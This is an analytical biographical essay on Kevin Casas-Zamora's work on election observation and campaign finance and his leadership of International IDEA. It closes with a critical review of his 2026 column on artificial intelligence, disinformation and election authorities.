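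Mexico was Casas-Zamora and Zovatto's model of enforcement, with large fines and an electoral authority that could inspect parties' books during a campaign. But Mexico also shows that such rules can have limited effect. Olson had pointed out in 2013 that there were many ways around the country's limits on private donations, and Casas-Zamora and Zovatto themselves cite collusion between organized crime and local governments in the states of Guerrero and Michoacán. This fits Casas-Zamora's remark at the launch that campaign finance is not the only way for criminals to enter politics, or even the most important one.

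### The Inter-American Dialogue and the mission to Colombia

After the OAS, Casas-Zamora joined the Inter-American Dialogue, a Washington policy centre, as the first director of its Peter D. Bell Rule of Law Program. The Dialogue had set up the programme in 2015, with support from the Ford Foundation, to work on democratic institutions, government accountability and human rights. By March 2018 he was a non-resident fellow living in San José, according to the Dialogue's *Dialogue Senior Fellow Casas-Zamora to Lead OAS Electoral Observation Mission in Colombia* (2018).

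The Colombian legislative elections of 11 March 2018 were the first since the peace agreement with the FARC, a former guerrilla movement that now took part as a political party. Casas-Zamora led a team of 20 experts and observers, much smaller than the one in Honduras. The first members arrived only six days before the vote, and the team visited 167 polling tables. In the OAS's *Informe Preliminar de la Misión de Veeduría Electoral* (2018), the team called election day the calmest in many years but condemned attacks on presidential candidates during the campaign.

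They also saw helpers marking ballots without asking the voters they were supposed to assist, and voters photographing their completed ballots, which can prove to a buyer that they voted as agreed. The authorities had seized large amounts of cash in three places. The mission took all this as a clear sign that vote buying persisted, though a team of that size could not tell how common it was.

The mission's findings on money resembled those in Casas-Zamora's own research. Colombia offered parties part of their subsidy before the election, but two days before the vote only 4 of the 76 organizations with candidates had received any. The rest had to wait until afterwards, as Costa Rican parties had in his earlier study. The law limited donations from individuals but exempted candidates and their relatives, who supplied much of the private money. Few candidates had reported their income and spending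 before election day. The mission recommended more public funding in advance, a legal duty to report during the campaign, and ceilings based on actual campaign costs.

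## International IDEA and the turn to artificial intelligence, 2019 to 2026

In June 2019 the member states of International IDEA chose Casas-Zamora as Secretary-General. He was then teaching in Costa Rica and sitting on a presidential commission for state reform, and he had already worked for the institute as a senior consultant on political finance (Simmonds, 2019, *International IDEA’s Council appoints Kevin Casas-Zamora as the new Secretary-General*). He started on 1 August as the fifth Secretary-General and the first from Latin America. On 1 December 2023 the members unanimously gave him a second five-year term, the last that the institute's rules allow.

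### What a Secretary-General can decide

The member states govern the institute through a Council, on which each has one representative. Under International IDEA's *Statutes*, the Council appoints the Secretary-General, sets the overall direction, and approves the yearly programme and budget. The Secretary-General leads the secretariat, hires its staff and represents the institute abroad. The *Rules of Procedure* (2024) also let him sign partnerships to carry out the approved programme, as long as he reports them to the Council. He takes part in Council meetings without a vote, and a smaller steering committee assesses his performance every year.

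Casas-Zamora has no authority over how any country runs its elections. The institute can do research, give advice, train officials and bring them together, but it cannot make rules for them. Members are supposed to set an example at home by upholding the rule of law and democratic pluralism. If one falls short, only the Council can suspend it, by a two-thirds majority. Contributions are voluntary, so the institute depends on the goodwill of governments it might criticize.

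International IDEA expanded under Casas-Zamora. By December 2023 it had 20 offices and more than 300 staff. It had opened an office in Washington in 2022 and planned another in Ukraine. The United States became an observer in 2022 and France a member in 2023. Casas-Zamora also oversaw new programmes on how climate change and digitalization affect democracy. In its announcement of his second term, International IDEA (2023) called the expansion "remarkable", but it gave no staff or office numbers for 2019, so readers cannot tell from it how fast the institute grew.

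### Eleven years of net decline

The expansion also included the Global State of Democracy, a series of reports that score countries on matters such as credible elections, effective parliaments and press freedom. According to the 2026 edition, 2025 was the 11th consecutive year in which declines outnumbered advances.

The losses were most widespread in the institutions that representative government depends on. Between 2020 and 2025, almost a quarter of countries declined in freedom of expression or freedom of the press. About one in five declined in the credibility of their elections, and about as many in how well parliament checked the executive. A staff commentary on the report, International IDEA's *Cracks in the bedrock* (2026), notes that Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom also had some of these problems.

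The same commentary makes the headline less dramatic by reporting that more than 80 per cent of scores did not change between 2020 and 2025, counting each country's score on each measure separately. The 11-year run therefore describes a lasting imbalance among the minority of scores that moved. Most countries stayed where they were, usually in the middle of the scale. The length of the run is also a little uncertain. *Reimagining democracy for an inclusive, peaceful, resilient and sustainable world* (Gavrili, 2026), a staff account of a speech Casas-Zamora gave in January 2026, put it at nine years, and one more year of data would only make it ten.

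### India's year as chair

Casas-Zamora gave that speech in New Delhi because India was chairing the Council for 2026. Gyanesh Kumar, the head of India's Election Commission, represented the country. On 1 December 2025, Kumar had told reporters that 37 democratic countries had invited India to take the chair and that the world recognized its elections as free and fair.

The fact-checking site BOOM called this misleading. Alphonso (2025), in *CEC Gyanesh Kumar’s Claim Of India “Invited” To Chair IDEA Is Misleading*, pointed out that the chair rotates and that the rules already listed India, Mauritius and Mexico for 2026. The membership figure was also wrong, since the institute has 35 members and the total of 37 includes two non-voting observers, the United States and Japan. The Council elects the chair each December, but it must follow the rotation list under the rules, so the result doesn't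 reflect how well a country runs its elections.

The Wire, an Indian news site, suggested that the commission was perhaps seeking legitimacy abroad to quieten doubts at home. Leaders of the opposition Congress party had accused the commission of rigging a 2024 state election and manipulating the electoral rolls. Kumar had answered them in June 2025 at a conference International IDEA hosted in Stockholm. He said that intense public scrutiny of the rolls amounted to an audit at every stage, according to Angad (2025) in *OUR ELECTIONS AMONG MOST RIGOROUS*.

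Casas-Zamora welcomed the new chair on 3 December, calling it "a motive for satisfaction" to have the world's largest democracy in the role, and proof that the institute was a global organization. He did not address Kumar's claim in his statement, but the International IDEA (2025) announcement that included it described the chair as rotating every year.

Casas-Zamora had no vote on the choice of India, but the year's programme is awkward for International IDEA. One of its two themes is the independence and professionalism of electoral management bodies, and International IDEA is working on it with the Indian election commission's training institute, according to *India’s 2026 Chairship*, published by International IDEA. The partnership gives International IDEA access to people who have organized elections for more than a billion voters, but makes it harder to comment on a commission whose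 impartiality the opposition disputes. In New Delhi, Casas-Zamora kept to general terms, saying that democracy can be restored "as long as electoral routes for political change remain open".

### Workshops and seminars on AI

The other theme of India's year is the future of democracy, and International IDEA (2025) lists "Democracy in the era of AI" among the theme's topics. The institute had started a digitalization and democracy programme in 2023 because election authorities were adopting AI faster than many of them could understand its effects. In 2025 it completed its first worldwide series of workshops on AI for election officials and civil society groups, including one in Johannesburg in April.

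Microsoft and OpenAI paid for the workshops, according to International IDEA's *Building electoral resilience from Africa to Latin America for the artificial-intelligence era*. Both companies sell AI systems that election authorities might buy, and both have an interest in how governments regulate them. Casas-Zamora had warned about the same kind of ongoing conflict of interest in campaign donations. The institute's staff still called for more openness from technology companies in a policy paper published the same year.

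Some of the institute's wider digital work in 2025 had more tangible results. The institute supported a code of conduct for digital campaigning in Albania and advised Chile's National Congress. It also published a method for studying what enables foreign information manipulation and who gains from it, and civil society groups then used the method in Côte d'Ivoire, Moldova, North Macedonia and Senegal.

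The meetings on AI led mostly to further meetings and documents. In May 2025 the institute brought Latin American and Caribbean election authorities to Panama for a first regional seminar on how new technologies affect elections. On 1 December 2025 it held an online exchange for its member states with over 80 participants. Speakers from the election authorities of South Africa, Mexico, the Netherlands and India described how they were using AI and stressed the need for risk assessments and human oversight. International IDEA's *Member State Exchange on Artificial Intelligence and Elections* reports that staff also presented a practical guide they were preparing for election authorities. They had consulted 65 authorities about the guide's principles in earlier workshops.

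In the same week, election commissions from southern Africa discussed AI at their annual conference in Eswatini. International IDEA and the commissions' forum published the resulting 30-page *Report of the Regional Roundtable, Artificial Intelligence in Electoral Processes* (2026), which makes recommendations on oversight and regional cooperation.

The second Latin American seminar took place in Santo Domingo on 29 and 30 July 2026, with the Dominican Republic's Central Electoral Board as co-host. Microsoft was again among the supporters, and its director for global elections spoke, along with officials from Costa Rica's TSE and the OAS. The organizers wanted to move towards common standards for the responsible use of AI in elections, but the programme in International IDEA's *II Regional Seminar* promised only recommendations for a regional roadmap. A survey of how the region's election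 authorities use AI was also published in Spanish.

### The column of July 2026

Casas-Zamora wrote his fullest statement on AI for the Santo Domingo seminar. Latinoamérica 21 published it in English as *The challenge of artificial intelligence for democracy*, and the Panamanian newspaper La Prensa ran the Spanish version, *El desafío de la inteligencia artificial para la democracia*, on 1 August 2026.

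He begins by saying that AI already affects how people in democracies get information, how campaigns persuade them and who holds power. He considers it an open question whether democracies will subject AI to their own rules before undemocratic powers impose theirs.

Casas-Zamora then turns to elections, where democracy depends on the concrete tasks of organizing the process, counting the votes, accepting the result and handing over power. These tasks need legal certainty, impartiality and good administration, but above all they need public trust. He therefore worries about AI even where it is not used to handle ballots, because an accurate count will not settle an election if enough people stop believing the authority that counts the votes.

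AI makes disinformation "cheaper, faster, and more convincing". It can deepen polarization, invade privacy and irreversibly damage the information environment, meaning the media, platforms and tools voters use to learn about parties, candidates and voting. It can also overwhelm election authorities, so that they can no longer guarantee a transparent process, reliable results or a level playing field, which had been Casas-Zamora's subject since his research on unequal campaign money.

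But Casas-Zamora thinks it would be short-sighted to see AI only as a threat. He argues that, with proper oversight, it can help the same authorities analyse information, detect interference, speed up procedures and publish electoral information in several languages. He considers halting the technology "neither possible nor desirable", so he thinks it should be governed instead.

He treats this as a political task and asks five questions without answering them. How do companies design the systems through which people debate politics online? What data went into the AI that authorities use in elections, and with what safeguards? How can humans keep meaningful oversight when public institutions rely on automated tools? How can small states and poorly funded authorities avoid falling behind rich countries and powerful corporations? And how can anyone ensure that AI systems give voters reasonably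 accurate and balanced information about an election, and that the systems' biases are noticed?

He advises election authorities to prepare before a major controversy breaks out by looking for their weak points, writing protocols, training staff, getting to know journalists and platforms, and communicating clearly with the public. He does not think preparation removes the risk, but he says it can prevent "a viral falsehood or an opaque decision" from destroying trust. An election authority can also damage trust itself by relying on a system whose decisions it cannot explain.

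The column strikes the same balance between risk and use as his opening remarks to the December 2025 exchange, but in far more detail. According to the staff's one-sentence paraphrase, he called in those remarks for a safe and responsible approach to new technologies to protect electoral integrity. International IDEA's *Putting democracy on the multilateral agenda* (September 2026) lists AI, along with foreign interference and illicit finance, among the pressures that no country can handle alone. This matches the column's call for a collective response, though the wording is his staff's.

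### Whether AI makes falsehoods more convincing

His claim about disinformation concerns both the falsehoods and the people who see them. His staff had examined both a year earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity*, Becker Castellaro, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) studied the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico. Campaigns and others there used generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video, both to mislead voters and to engage them.

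They largely support Casas-Zamora on the falsehoods themselves. Generative AI makes disinformation campaigns cheaper and lets more people run them. Its output is often indistinguishable from human work, and it can remove the clumsy language that used to expose foreign operations. No one can yet detect such material quickly and accurately enough to prevent the worst harm.

They are much more sceptical about the effect on voters. In 2024 they found only isolated and limited uses of the technology, with little observable effect on results. They argue that demand for falsehoods matters more than supply, because people who distrust institutions or are strongly partisan look for material that confirms what they already think, and there was plenty of it before generative AI. A campaign also needs ways to spread its message and a community willing to believe it, which a better fake video does not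 provide.

This argument has two weaknesses. Some of the research behind it, including a 2020 study that found online information did little to change how people vote, came out before generative tools were widely available. Becker Castellaro and colleagues themselves also say that isolating AI's effect on an election is nearly impossible. If so, the lack of an observed large effect is only weak evidence that there was none. They expected the impact to grow as the technology improved, and the systems of 2026 are far better than those of 2024.

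More recent figures show that the practice has become common. Ríos Tobar (2026), in *De Colombia a Brasil*, cites a report by the German Marshall Fund, a Washington policy organization, that covers elections in 30 countries since late 2023 and found significant campaigns using deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) in 39 per cent of the elections it monitored. Ríos Tobar, the institute's director for Latin America and the Caribbean, adds that AI helped spread the mass disinformation behind claims of fraud in the region's 2026 elections, but she thinks the catastrophic forecasts of two years earlier were too alarmist. The 39 per cent figure measures how often people tried such campaigns, and a deepfake campaign can be significant without changing many votes.

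Casas-Zamora is right that AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce and harder to recognize, but it is much less certain that voters believe more falsehoods as a result. His main concern is trust in the authorities, so his argument does not depend on voters changing their votes. Becker Castellaro and colleagues thought people were using AI mostly to add to confusion and reinforce existing stories that weaken that trust.

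The column leaves out one harm despite clear evidence of it. In Brazil and Mexico, people used AI to make demeaning and sexual images of candidates without their consent, and the targets were disproportionately women and LGBTQIA+ candidates. These images do damage even if every voter knows they are fake, because they can drive people out of politics.

### Whether AI helps election authorities

There is less evidence for the benefits. According to Ríos Tobar, the institute's regional survey found election authorities moving from exploring AI to adopting it. They were using or considering it for routine administration, answering the public, official communications, cybersecurity and auditing spending. Auditing is of particular interest because Argentina had employed so few people to enforce its campaign finance law.

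But a list that combines tools in use with tools under consideration shows interest in AI rather than results. To know whether AI helps, one would want to compare an authority's work before and after it adopted a tool, for example how long it took to audit a party's accounts and how many mistakes it made. Neither Ríos Tobar's column nor the institute's account of the December exchange contains such a comparison. Casas-Zamora's claim that AI "can" help is modest enough to be plausible without one, but it is not yet a reason for a poorly funded authority to spend money on AI.

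His example of translation also needs some care. Becker Castellaro and colleagues report that AI models work better in English than in other languages, and that developers often train them on English text machine-translated into Spanish. If a model has trouble with local context in Spanish, an authority should expect more errors in languages with far less training text. A wrong polling date in a minority language would be worse than no translation, since the officials checking it may not be able to read it. Human review would solve the problem but reduce the savings.

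### Rules and enforcement

Casas-Zamora says governments should protect rights without stifling innovation, election authorities should protect the process, researchers and civil society should monitor, and international organizations should raise the alarm. He does not say which of these duties should be legally required. A country that followed his advice would still have to decide whether campaigns must label AI-generated material, whether platforms must remove a deepfake just before a vote, and who would fine them if they refused. He also does not say who would pay for the preparation he wants in poorer states.

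His staff make more specific recommendations. Becker Castellaro and colleagues want platforms to disclose the data they use to train their algorithms, explain to users why they see particular content, and open their data to independent auditors. Companies can decline to do this unless a legislature requires it. Becker Castellaro and colleagues also found that most AI policies neglect electoral manipulation, and that many Latin American strategies are vague about elections or don't mention them.

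Much of Casas-Zamora's advice depends on cooperation from platforms. He suggests building relationships with them before an election, which will help when a company is willing to cooperate but gives an election authority no power over one that isn't. A short column for a seminar is not the place for a draft law, however, and as the head of an organization of 35 governments, he has reason to avoid proposals that some of them would reject.
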